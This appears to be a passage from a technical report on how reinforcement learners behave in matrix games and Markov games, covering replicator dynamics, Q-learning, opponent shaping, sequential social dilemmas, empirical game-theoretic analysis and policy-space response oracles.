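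Once we know the given payoffs, we can use a weight estimated in one game to predict behaviour in another. In the first variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 3.9, so the agent should cooperate if its weight is above about 0.03. In the second variant, cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1.9 and raises its partner's by 2.1, so the weight must be above about 0.9. An agent that cooperates in the standard game has a weight above 1/3, so it should also cooperate in the first variant. If it defects there, no constant weight can explain its behaviour. If it defects in the second variant, its weight is between 1/3 and about 0.9, and further games can narrow the range.

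The objection is weakest for agents whose designers set the weight, because their concern for others is written in code rather than inferred. Even then, the behaviour they learn may not match the weight. McKee and colleagues found that the target angle predicted behaviour in both of their games, which supports the idea, but they trained separate agents and tuned λ separately for each game.

A transformation that varies with the situation is more flexible, but it can be tested only if the rule for choosing it is fixed in advance. Wagner and Arkin met this condition by selecting their rule on one set of matrices and testing it on another, though they tested what payoffs the rule earned, not whether it described anyone's behavior. Yao and colleagues refitted their weights in every round and did not carry them over to a second game. A stricter test would estimate θ from the middle rounds of the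 production game and use it to predict what the same model does in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent whose weight really was 1 would cooperate there, while one that had cooperated only for the sake of later rounds would defect.

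## What do reinforcement learners do in a matrix game?

Although a reinforcement learner normally sees only its own rewards, the payoff matrix still governs where its learning leads, because it determines which action pays better on average against what the partner is currently doing. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, the average payoffs in the three standard games are:

| Game | Cooperating | Defecting | Advantage of cooperating |
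|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3q | 3q + 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4q | 2q + 1 | 2q − 1 |
| Chicken | 2q + 1 | 4q | 1 − 2q |

The advantage is constant in the Prisoner's Dilemma and changes sign at q = 1/2 in the other two games.

### Replicator and gradient dynamics

The replicator equation turns these advantages into a path. If p is the agent's own probability of cooperating, then

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (advantage of cooperating)

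For a learner, p is the probability of cooperating, while in evolutionary game theory it is the share of a population that cooperates, which grows when cooperators do better than average.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, p falls towards 0 from any starting point below 1. An agent that starts out cooperating 99 per cent of the time takes 4.6 units of time to reach 50 per cent, and another 4.6 to reach 1 per cent.

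In the Stag Hunt, both agents end up cooperating if their initial probabilities of cooperating, p and q, sum to more than 1, and both end up defecting if the sum is less than 1. If one agent starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, the first initially becomes less likely to cooperate, but the second's probability rises faster than the first's falls, and both eventually cooperate.

In Chicken, the agent that starts out less likely to cooperate ends up always defecting, and the other ends up always cooperating. A tiny initial difference can therefore decide which agent gets the payoff of 4 and which gets 1. If the two start equally likely to cooperate, both probabilities approach one half. This exception applies when a designer trains one policy against a copy of itself, because the copies' probabilities stay equal.

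Gradient dynamics leave out the factor p(1 − p), so each agent moves in the direction that raises its own average payoff, at a speed equal to the advantage. Leaving out the factor doesn't change the endpoints in these three games. In Matching Pennies, however, gradient learners circle the equilibrium without reaching it, although their average payoff approaches the equilibrium payoff, as Garrido-Merchán explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). Real programs learn in steps, which moves them further from the equilibrium. In Garrido-Merchán's continuous version of the game, with a step size of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows 2.7-fold in 200 steps. If each agent instead takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies it from the original point, the distance shrinks by almost two thirds.

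### From the equation to a learning program

A simple rule called cross-learning shows why the replicator equation has anything to do with learning. After each round, the agent raises the probability of the action it took in proportion to the payoff u, which we scale to lie between 0 and 1. If it cooperated, p rises by αu(1 − p), where α is a small learning rate. If it defected, p falls by αup. The agent cooperates with probability p, so the expected change is

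p·αu_C(1 − p) − (1 − p)·αu_D·p = αp(1 − p)(u_C − u_D)

where u_C and u_D are the average payoffs for cooperating and defecting. This is the replicator equation multiplied by α. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that as α shrinks, the learner's random path follows the equation over any fixed stretch of suitably rescaled time.

Q-learning, a more widely used method, stores an estimate of each action's worth, called its Q-value, and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new reward. The learner often chooses actions by Boltzmann exploration, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/τ). A higher temperature τ makes choices more random. The equation for this learner is the replicator equation plus a term that pulls the agent towards choosing all actions equally often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, p settles at 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), which is about 0.27 at a temperature of 1 and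 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1.

This equation assumes that the agent updates every Q-value at every step, but ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the action just taken. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows that this difference can greatly change the outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The equation predicts that both agents will settle at a cooperation probability of about 0.23 within a few hundred steps. In one run that began at 0.9 and 0.7, both agents instead cooperated almost all the time for about two million steps. Cooperation then collapsed, and the agents eventually fell into permanent oscillations.

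The delay occurs because agents that almost always cooperate rarely update their estimate of the value of defecting, so their estimate stays too low for a very long time. A researcher who stopped the run after a million steps would have reported stable cooperation. With a discount factor of 0, the learners did settle around the predicted point. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports a similar problem with another continuous-time theory of Q-learning, which matched simulations well at its baseline settings but less well at others.

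Exploration that never stops can also affect which equilibrium agents play most often. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation yields 4 for each agent, cooperating alone yields 1, and defecting always yields 3, so cooperation is better only if q exceeds two thirds. The agents take turns revising their actions and usually pick the better one. At a moderate level of randomness, they spend 12 per cent of their time in mutual cooperation and 85 per cent in mutual defection. As the randomness shrinks, mutual defection takes up nearly all of their time, although both would earn more from mutual cooperation. More training would not help, because the agents are drawn to the equilibrium that better withstands a partner's mistakes. In the standard Stag Hunt used in this report, where the threshold is one half, they would divide their time equally between the two equilibria.

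### Independent and joint-action learners

To see whether agents do better when they keep track of their partners, Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared two kinds of Q-learner in games where both agents receive the same payoff. An independent learner keeps one Q-value for each of its own actions and ignores its partner. A joint-action learner observes its partner's actions and keeps a Q-value for every cell of the payoff matrix, so it gradually learns the whole matrix. To choose an action, it averages the Q-values for each of its own actions, weighted by how often its partner has taken each action.

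Their climbing game shows how both kinds can miss the best outcome:

| | A: a0 | A: a1 | A: a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B: b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B: b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At first both agents choose almost at random. Agent A then earns about −6.3 on average from a0, −7.7 from a1 and 3.7 from a2. Agent B earns about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 from its three actions. Both therefore gradually shift to their third action and receive 5. While A stays with a2, B discovers that b1 earns 6, and once B has switched, A discovers that a1 earns 7. This pair of actions is an equilibrium, and the agents stay there.

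The cell worth 11 is also an equilibrium, but an agent that moves towards it alone receives −30. If B chooses only between b0 and b1, A must see b0 more than 77 per cent of the time before a0 becomes its best action, and B's occasional exploration produces b0 far less often than that. Knowing the matrix does not solve the problem, because a joint-action learner with the 11 in its table still weights that payoff by how often its partner has chosen b0, which is rarely. In a simple coordination game, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent ones. They also show that both kinds almost surely reach an equilibrium in common-payoff games if exploration fades in the right way, though not necessarily the best equilibrium.

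A joint-action learner can make better use of its table by judging each action by the best cell it could lead to. In the climbing game, this optimistic rule would lead both agents to choose the actions that yield 11. It did badly in another game, which had two equally good equilibria and a penalty if the agents aimed for different ones, because they had no way to agree on which to choose. When Claus and Boutilier had the agents also consider their partner's observed behaviour, they reached one of the best equilibria every time. Independent learners have no such table, but later researchers made them lenient, so that early in training they ignore many of the low rewards that a partner's exploration may have caused.

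### What memory adds

These learners play the same game many times but do not base their actions on earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner like this cannot reward cooperation or punish defection, so defecting is always better. An agent that remembers only the previous round can respond differently to each of its four possible outcomes.

The simplest threat is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Suppose that after each round, the game continues with probability δ. If both agents follow grim trigger, each expects a total of R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

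δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

When δ is exactly one third, the game lasts one and a half rounds on average and both options are worth 4.5. The threat is credible because neither agent gains by cooperating alone once both are defecting forever. A learner's discount factor has the same effect in the calculation as δ.

Grim trigger works badly for learners, however, because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. It cooperates if both agents took the same action in the previous round and defects if they did not. After a lone defection, both agents defect once and then return to cooperation. The defector gets 4 and then 1 instead of 3 twice, so this punishment deters defection only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P), or one half.

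Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. In this game it deters defection when δ is at least 1/3, but above that threshold an agent whose partner also plays tit-for-tat does better to forgive a defection than to punish it. If the agent retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other and it receives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, whereas if it forgives, it receives 3 in every round. This helps explain a result in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023). When a Q-learner with one round of memory plays against itself, always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov can each be a stable outcome, but tit-for-tat cannot.

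Self-interested agents can sustain cooperation when δ meets the threshold of one third, but learners won't necessarily learn to cooperate, because always defecting is an equilibrium for every value of δ.

### Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), an early test, trained a variety of Q-learners against either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that is part of an unchanging environment from the learner's point of view. They all had difficulty against another learner, whose behaviour kept changing as it adapted. Those that fared best remembered more rounds, explored for longer, and stored their values in lookup tables rather than recurrent neural networks.

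Bertrand and colleagues later proved that Q-learners can escape mutual defection under certain conditions. Their two agents share one table of Q-values, which starts with optimistic values. With a discount factor of 0.6 and the payoffs used here, permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start above 2.5. The agents begin by always defecting. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperating looks better, and both agents switch. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until they learn not to defect after mutual cooperation, which gives them the Pavlov strategy. The proof relies heavily on the shared table, which makes both agents change their policy at the same moment, whereas two separate learners are not guaranteed to do so.

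Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied separate learners that never stop exploring, so they switch between policies indefinitely. The relevant measure is then how much time they spend in cooperative policies. Meylahn and Schäfer compared Pavlov with always defecting by asking how small a change in Q-values would tip an agent out of each. If ε is the exploration rate, they predict that cooperative policies will dominate when the discount factor is above

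2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}

For the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, this threshold is 1 with almost no exploration and higher with more. Since a discount factor must be below 1, the formula predicts that these learners will mostly defect however much they value the future. If R were 3.6 instead of 3 and ε were 0.1, the threshold would be about 0.69. In simulations of 13,680 combinations of settings, the formula was a good guide to when mutual defection stopped dominating, but a weaker one to when agents would spend most rounds in mutual cooperation. Grim trigger, which can sustain cooperation at the lowest discount factors, hardly ever appeared.

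### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

All of these learners treat the partner's policy as fixed at each update, even though the partner is learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that drops this assumption. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that most increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the step it expects a naive partner to take next. The resulting update is

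θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The term α∇₁V₁ is the naive update. In the correction, ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the partner's policy would affect the agent's own reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects what the partner will learn. The agent therefore moves towards policies that teach its partner to behave in ways that benefit the agent.

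In a single round, where a policy is a probability of cooperating, ∇₁∇₂V₂ equals R + P − S − T. This is twice the joint part (JC) of Kelley and Thibaut's decomposition, so it is 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in the Stag Hunt and −2 in Chicken. LOLA therefore has no effect in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because the partner's incentive to defect is the same whatever the agent does. An agent with memory can change that incentive by making its own cooperation depend on the partner's.

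Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory, a discount factor of 0.96 and payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and LOLA learners −1.06. By the researchers' measure, the LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the naive learners. A separate comparison gives a payoff matrix in which the actions are learning rules:

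| | Agent 2: naive | Agent 2: LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Agent 1: LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the dominant choice here, and both agents do best when both use it. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely for a strategy could exploit a LOLA learner.

When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since the agents expect to shape their partners without being shaped in return. In one-round Chicken, for example, the correction pushes each agent towards defection because it assumes that its partner will learn to swerve. If η is 0.2 and both agents start with a cooperation probability of one half, both end up always defecting and receive 0. *COLA* was one of several attempts to fix this. Another, described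 in *LOQA* (2024), blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees.

Researchers now call this whole approach opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends it to language models, divides the methods into two families. Some build the partner's update into the agent's own, as LOLA does. Others use meta-learning, in which an agent learns from experience how its behaviour changes what its partners learn, so it can plan further ahead than one step. A newer method, Advantage Alignment, is simpler to compute. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average prospects in that situation. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

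A₁(t) + βγ·[Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)]·A₂(t)

where the sum runs over earlier times k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. The expression has the same form as uᵢ + w·uⱼ, the effective payoff of an agent that puts a weight w on its partner's payoff, except that the weight now depends on history. If the interaction has gone well for agent 1, it learns to favour actions that help its partner. If it has gone badly, the weight is negative and agent 1 learns to favour actions that hurt its partner. This makes the method a form of reciprocity, and it works with more than two agents and with agents that observe only part of their environment.

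Opponent shaping matters for language models because ordinary training appears to make them selfish in social dilemmas. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning consistently led several open-source models to play greedily in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. The paper proposes Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, as a remedy.

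Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents may not need a special update rule to cooperate. They trained sequence models, which choose actions based on the history so far, against varied partners. The models learned to adapt to each partner within an episode. This adaptation made them open to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other eventually led both to cooperate. Unlike LOLA, this method needs no built-in assumption about how the partner learns, but it relies on diverse training partners.

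### What a two-by-two game can test

Small matrix games are useful for testing algorithms because researchers can work out every equilibrium and often the exact learning path. If naive learners defect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperation is an equilibrium, the cause must be the way they learn, since the game involves no difficult perception or complicated environment.

High rates of cooperation are harder to interpret, because they might come from reciprocity, from unconditional cooperation, or from a value the learner has not yet corrected, as in the two-million-step run by Goll and colleagues. A tester can separate these by replacing the partner with one that defects for a while and then cooperates again. A reciprocator will retaliate and then return to cooperation, while an unconditional cooperator will keep cooperating while the partner defects. Results can also depend on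 the exact payoffs, as they did when R changed from 3 to 3.6, so a tester should vary the payoffs along with the starting values, the exploration rate and the length of training.

Learners that behave well in two-by-two games may not behave well in larger ones. With two agents and two actions, the replicator equation describes a point moving in a square, and the point can settle or cycle but cannot move chaotically. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021) proves that with enough actions, replicator dynamics can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system. The climbing game traps learners in suboptimal outcomes even though each agent has only three actions and their interests do not conflict.

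A matrix game also makes cooperation a single action, whereas a deep reinforcement learner in a grid world has to discover which long sequences of movements amount to cooperation before it can learn whether cooperating increases its reward.

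## Can a matrix describe interaction that unfolds over time?

A real warehouse robot would reach the crates through hundreds of small movements, and along the way it might see where the other robot was heading. Researchers usually model such an interaction as a Markov game. They can still build a payoff matrix from it by treating whole policies as the actions.

### States, rewards and returns

A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and combination of actions, a reward function rᵢ for each agent, and a discount factor γ. At every step all agents act at once, each receives its reward, and the state changes. In a partially observable Markov game, each agent sees only part of the state. If the agents follow fixed policies from state s, agent i's return is its expected discounted reward:

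Vᵢ(s) = E[rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + …]

where rᵢ(t) is its reward at step t. When there is only one state, the agents face the same matrix at every step. If they also ignore the past, each return is the ordinary payoff multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). This only changes the unit, so the equilibria are those of the matrix.

With more than one state, agents can depend on each other in ways that don't show up in the rewards of any single step. Suppose two boats fish in a pond. At each step, a boat earns 2 for fishing lightly and 3 for fishing heavily, whatever the other boat does. The fish always survive to the next step if both boats fish lightly, survive with probability one half if one fishes heavily, and never survive if both do. Once the fish are gone, neither boat earns anything. If C is the policy of always fishing lightly and D the policy of always fishing heavily, the returns are R = 2/(1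 − γ), S = 2/(1 − γ/2), T = 3/(1 − γ/2) and P = 3.

| Discount factor | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 3.85 | 2.63 | 3.95 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 3 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.8 | 10 | 3.33 | 5 | 3 | Concord |

The rows describe the same pond and differ only in the weight placed on later rewards, which determines whether the boats face a social dilemma.

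Each entry in such a matrix belongs to a pair of policies. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a zero-sum game that alternates between two states, with a discount factor of 0.9. One fixed policy earns 6.71 against a certain partner, but the most any policy can guarantee against a best-responding partner is 4.74. The higher figure reflects the partner's mistakes rather than the first agent's skill.

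### Why not list every strategy?

Game theorists' older model of interaction over time is the extensive-form game, or game tree. Each node is a point where an agent moves, each branch is an action, and nodes that an agent cannot tell apart form an information set. A tree keeps every history separate, whereas a Markov game merges all histories that lead to the same state.

As Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, every finite game tree has an equivalent payoff matrix, but the matrix is exponentially larger. A strategy has to specify an action for every situation the agent might face. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice, there are five such situations (the start, and one after each of the four possible outcomes), so each agent has 2⁵ = 32 strategies. With three rounds, there are 21 situations and 2,097,152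 strategies. No table could list every strategy for an episode of a thousand steps, so a usable matrix must leave out almost all of them.

### Sequential social dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues build a payoff matrix for a Markov game M from two separate sets of policies, cooperative ones (Πᶜ) and defecting ones (Πᴰ). A policy from each set, πᶜ and πᴰ, stands for C and D, and the agents' returns under these policies from a starting state s give the four entries of the empirical payoff matrix, R(s), P(s), S(s) and T(s). The game, together with its two policy sets, is a sequential social dilemma if, for some state, these entries satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma in a matrix game. Cooperation in a long interaction is usually a matter of degree, so the definition uses a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count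 as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

Leibo and colleagues applied this to two games on a grid. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a set number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam, and a rival that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing in itself, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius.

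The agents were deep Q-networks, independent Q-learners that use a neural network to compute their Q-values. In Gathering, they learned to fire more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more often when the radius and the group reward were larger. They learned to do this either by meeting before the hunt or by finding the prey and waiting for the other wolf.

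To get from this behaviour to matrices, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They sorted policies by the environment in which the agents had learned them. Gathering policies counted as cooperative if they came from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and as defecting if they came from ones with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, a large radius and group reward marked the cooperative policies.
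2. They drew one cooperative and one defecting policy for each agent.
3. They ran the four possible pairings for an episode and entered the rewards in the four cells.
4. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, separately for each environment they tested.

Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arises because an aggressive agent can take all the apples while a peaceful rival is out of the game. Fear arises because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and Chickens, depending on the settings.

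Sorting policies by training environment can make the matrix measure more than the effect of cooperating or defecting. An agent that learned among scarce apples, for example, may be more aggressive and also better at finding apples, and both differences would affect its returns.

### What network size changed

The most important finding was that agents with larger networks defected more than those with smaller ones in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, although both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better able to learn the harder policy in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples almost without regard to its rival, but to defect it must learn to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordination.

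A payoff matrix cannot represent how hard a policy is to learn, because it contains only the returns of finished policies. A learner in a matrix game can carry out either action perfectly from the first round, so it never has to learn how to defect. If two games have the same four payoffs, any theory that uses only those payoffs must predict the same behaviour in both. One could subtract a penalty for learning difficulty from the payoffs for defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack, but the size of those penalties cannot be worked out from the returns. A researcher would have to train agents in each game to find them, and would then need a new matrix for every network size.

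The evidence for the explanation is less direct than the evidence for the effect. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes and inferred each policy's difficulty from what the policy involves, without measuring that difficulty separately.

They also found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, valuing the future makes cooperation easier to sustain, because punishment comes later. But in Gathering, the benefit of defection comes later, because firing takes time now and lets the agent collect apples undisturbed afterwards.

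DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, suggests that such trained agents approximate the rational agent of economics. The result on network size is a reason to doubt this, since a fully rational agent's choice would not depend on how hard a policy was to learn.

### A Stag Hunt that learners fail to see

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, studied learning difficulty more directly. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent receives 25 if they reach the stag together, −1 if it reaches the stag alone and 2 for a plant. An episode ends once both have received a reward. The researchers made eight variants by fixing or randomising the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and its movement. When its movement was not random,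 the stag approached the nearest agent.

In five variants, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, they almost always foraged and earned about 4 between them, when they could have earned 50. Yasir and colleagues obtained cooperative policies for these three variants by first training agents in versions where plants were worth nothing, then restoring the original rewards. They ran each pairing of policies for 5,000 episodes. The table shows the first agent's average payoffs and how likely its partner must be to hunt for hunting to give the higher average payoff.

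| What is random | R | S | T | P | Hunting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Stag's movement, agents' start | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| All three | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

All three matrices are Stag Hunts, though R is well below 25 because even the cooperative policies did not always hunt. Yasir and colleagues describe mutual foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the safer one for an agent unsure of its partner. The usual test in a symmetric two-by-two game is which action earns more on average against a partner equally likely to choose either. But by that test, hunting is risk-dominant in all three matrices by a wide margin. In the first variant, an agent would average 7.89 from hunting and 2.00 from foraging.

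The matrices therefore give the agents little reason to forage. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward. It had no partner to distrust, yet it did about as badly in the same three variants. Learners probably seldom discover what hunting is worth because they rarely catch a randomly moving stag together by accident. Twelve times as much training, with a search over the algorithm's settings, did not help. The early training without plant rewards did, and the agents continued to hunt after the plants regained their value. The same environment, and therefore the same matrix, led to either equilibrium depending on how training began.

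The study attributes the agents' failure to the complexity of the environment, but the amount of randomness does not fully explain the results. The agents learned to hunt when both the stag's starting position and its movement were random, but not when only its movement was random.

### Does the name still imply a measurement?

Later researchers changed the definition in different ways. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) replaces the two separate sets of policies with a single range, in which πᶜ need only be more cooperative than πᴰ. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes sequential social dilemmas as games where selfish actions bring immediate benefits and affect the group over a longer time, which fits overfishing better than Gathering. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference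 on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) defines a sequential social dilemma simply as a partially observable Markov game with N agents, which would include a game of pure cooperation. Recent work may therefore use the term for an environment whose matrix no one has estimated.

### Empirical games and their errors

Leibo and colleagues' method is a special case of empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers simulate chosen strategies against one another and analyse the resulting table as a game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, distinguish this empirical game from the underlying game, which includes every strategy and the true payoffs. Their running example is a series of three auctions with three bidders. Each bidder offers a fixed percentage (30, 50 or 70) of what the next item would add to the value of its purchases. After 10,000 simulations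 of each distinct combination of strategies, the only equilibrium without randomisation was for all three to offer 30 per cent. Because the bidders are interchangeable, only 10 of the 27 combinations were distinct and had to be simulated. With ten bidders and ten strategies, there would be 92,378 distinct combinations.

Chance can make an estimated matrix misleading. In a similar auction game, Wellman and colleagues found many spurious equilibria, which exist in the estimated game but not in the true one, when they used 100 simulations per combination. These gradually disappeared as the number rose to 1,000. A standard bound gives the number of runs per cell that is enough to put every payoff within ε of its true value, except with probability δ:

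m = c²·ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

Here c is the range within which a single run's payoff can fall, and k is the number of payoffs in the table.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on which payoffs are being compared. At a discount factor of 0.48, the pond is a Prisoner's Dilemma only because T exceeds R by 0.10, so a researcher needs to know each payoff to within 0.05 to be sure of the classification. Returns in the pond span less than 4 units, so with eight payoffs and 95 per cent confidence the formula gives about 18,500 runs per cell. Yasir and colleagues' payoffs span 26 units, and their 5,000 episodes guarantee accuracy only to within about 0.62. But P exceeds S by at least 1.3 for both agents in every matrix, and the other relevant gaps are larger, so this is accurate enough for their classification.

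The formula accounts for random variation within the runs, but not in training. Lanctot and colleagues found that independent learners adapt too closely to the partners they train with and do worse with others. R may therefore be higher if the two cooperative policies learned together than if they come from separate training runs, even if both estimates of R are exact.

Simulating the same strategies more often also does not test the strategies left out of the table. An agent's regret is the most it could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Regret is zero for every agent in an equilibrium, and adding strategies to the table can only raise it or leave it unchanged. In the auctions, offering 20 per cent might be better still, but the table does not include that strategy. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) gives a zero-sum example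 in which the equilibrium of the empirical game is the least stable of that game's strategy combinations once agents can use the full set of strategies.

Leaving a policy out of the matrix can also hide an equilibrium. Suppose a boat in the pond plays grim trigger, with light fishing as cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.48, two boats with this policy earn 3.85 each. A boat that always fishes heavily earns 3 in the first step, and 3 more in the second if the fish survive, for a return of 3 + 0.48 × ½ × 3 = 3.72. Neither boat gains by switching, so light fishing can be stable, even though heavy fishing was the only equilibrium in the matrix with two policies.

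### Letting the matrix grow

Policy-space response oracles, the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, search for missing strategies automatically. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a good response to given opponents, usually a reinforcement learner. The loop runs as follows:

1. Give each agent one policy, such as moving at random.
2. Run every combination of the current policies and enter the average returns in a payoff matrix.
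3. Compute a probability distribution over each agent's policies from the matrix. A common choice is a Nash equilibrium.
4. For each agent, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' distributions. The opponents do not learn during this step, so the learner faces a stable environment.
5. Add the new policies to the matrix and return to step 2. Stop when new policies no longer earn noticeably more than the current ones.

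Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the loop. If both agents start with rock, the best response is paper. In the matrix of rock and paper, both agents play paper at equilibrium, so the next best response is scissors. Once the matrix includes all three strategies, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third, and no new policy can gain. Here the loop had to find every strategy in the game, which is the worst case. The loop is practical for large games only when a small set of policies represents the rest well.

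The loop can also stop too soon. Suppose the discount factor is 0.48 and both boats in the pond start by fishing lightly. The best response is to fish heavily. In the new matrix, the equilibrium is for both to fish heavily, and the best response to that is also to fish heavily, so the loop stops. This is a genuine equilibrium, but the loop never adds the retaliating policy that would have sustained light fishing. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as overfitting to one equilibrium. One remedy, from the original paper, is to give every policy in the matrix a minimum probability in step 3, so that new policies also train against opponents outside the equilibrium.

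The loop's conclusion also depends on how well its oracle searches. If training finds no better response, the learner may have missed one. Bighashdel and colleagues call an equilibrium that has been tested only by such a limited search "resource-bounded". A stronger learner, or a different kind, might still find a better response. In a recent variant, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), large language models generate the new policies.

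### Building a world around a matrix

Designers can also start with a matrix and build a world around it. Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent tests, does this in a group of games labelled "in the matrix". In these games, as described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), agents walk around collecting tokens, and each kind of token represents one action in a payoff matrix. When one agent hits another with a beam, the two play the matrix game. The proportion of an agent's tokens that are of each kind becomes its probability of playing the corresponding action, and each agent receives its average payoff under those probabilities.

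Suppose the matrix is the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. The first agent holds three C tokens and one D token, and the second holds one of each. The first therefore cooperates with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.5. The first agent receives an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 when it cooperates and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 when it defects. Its overall average is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.75, and the same method gives 2.75 for the second agent.

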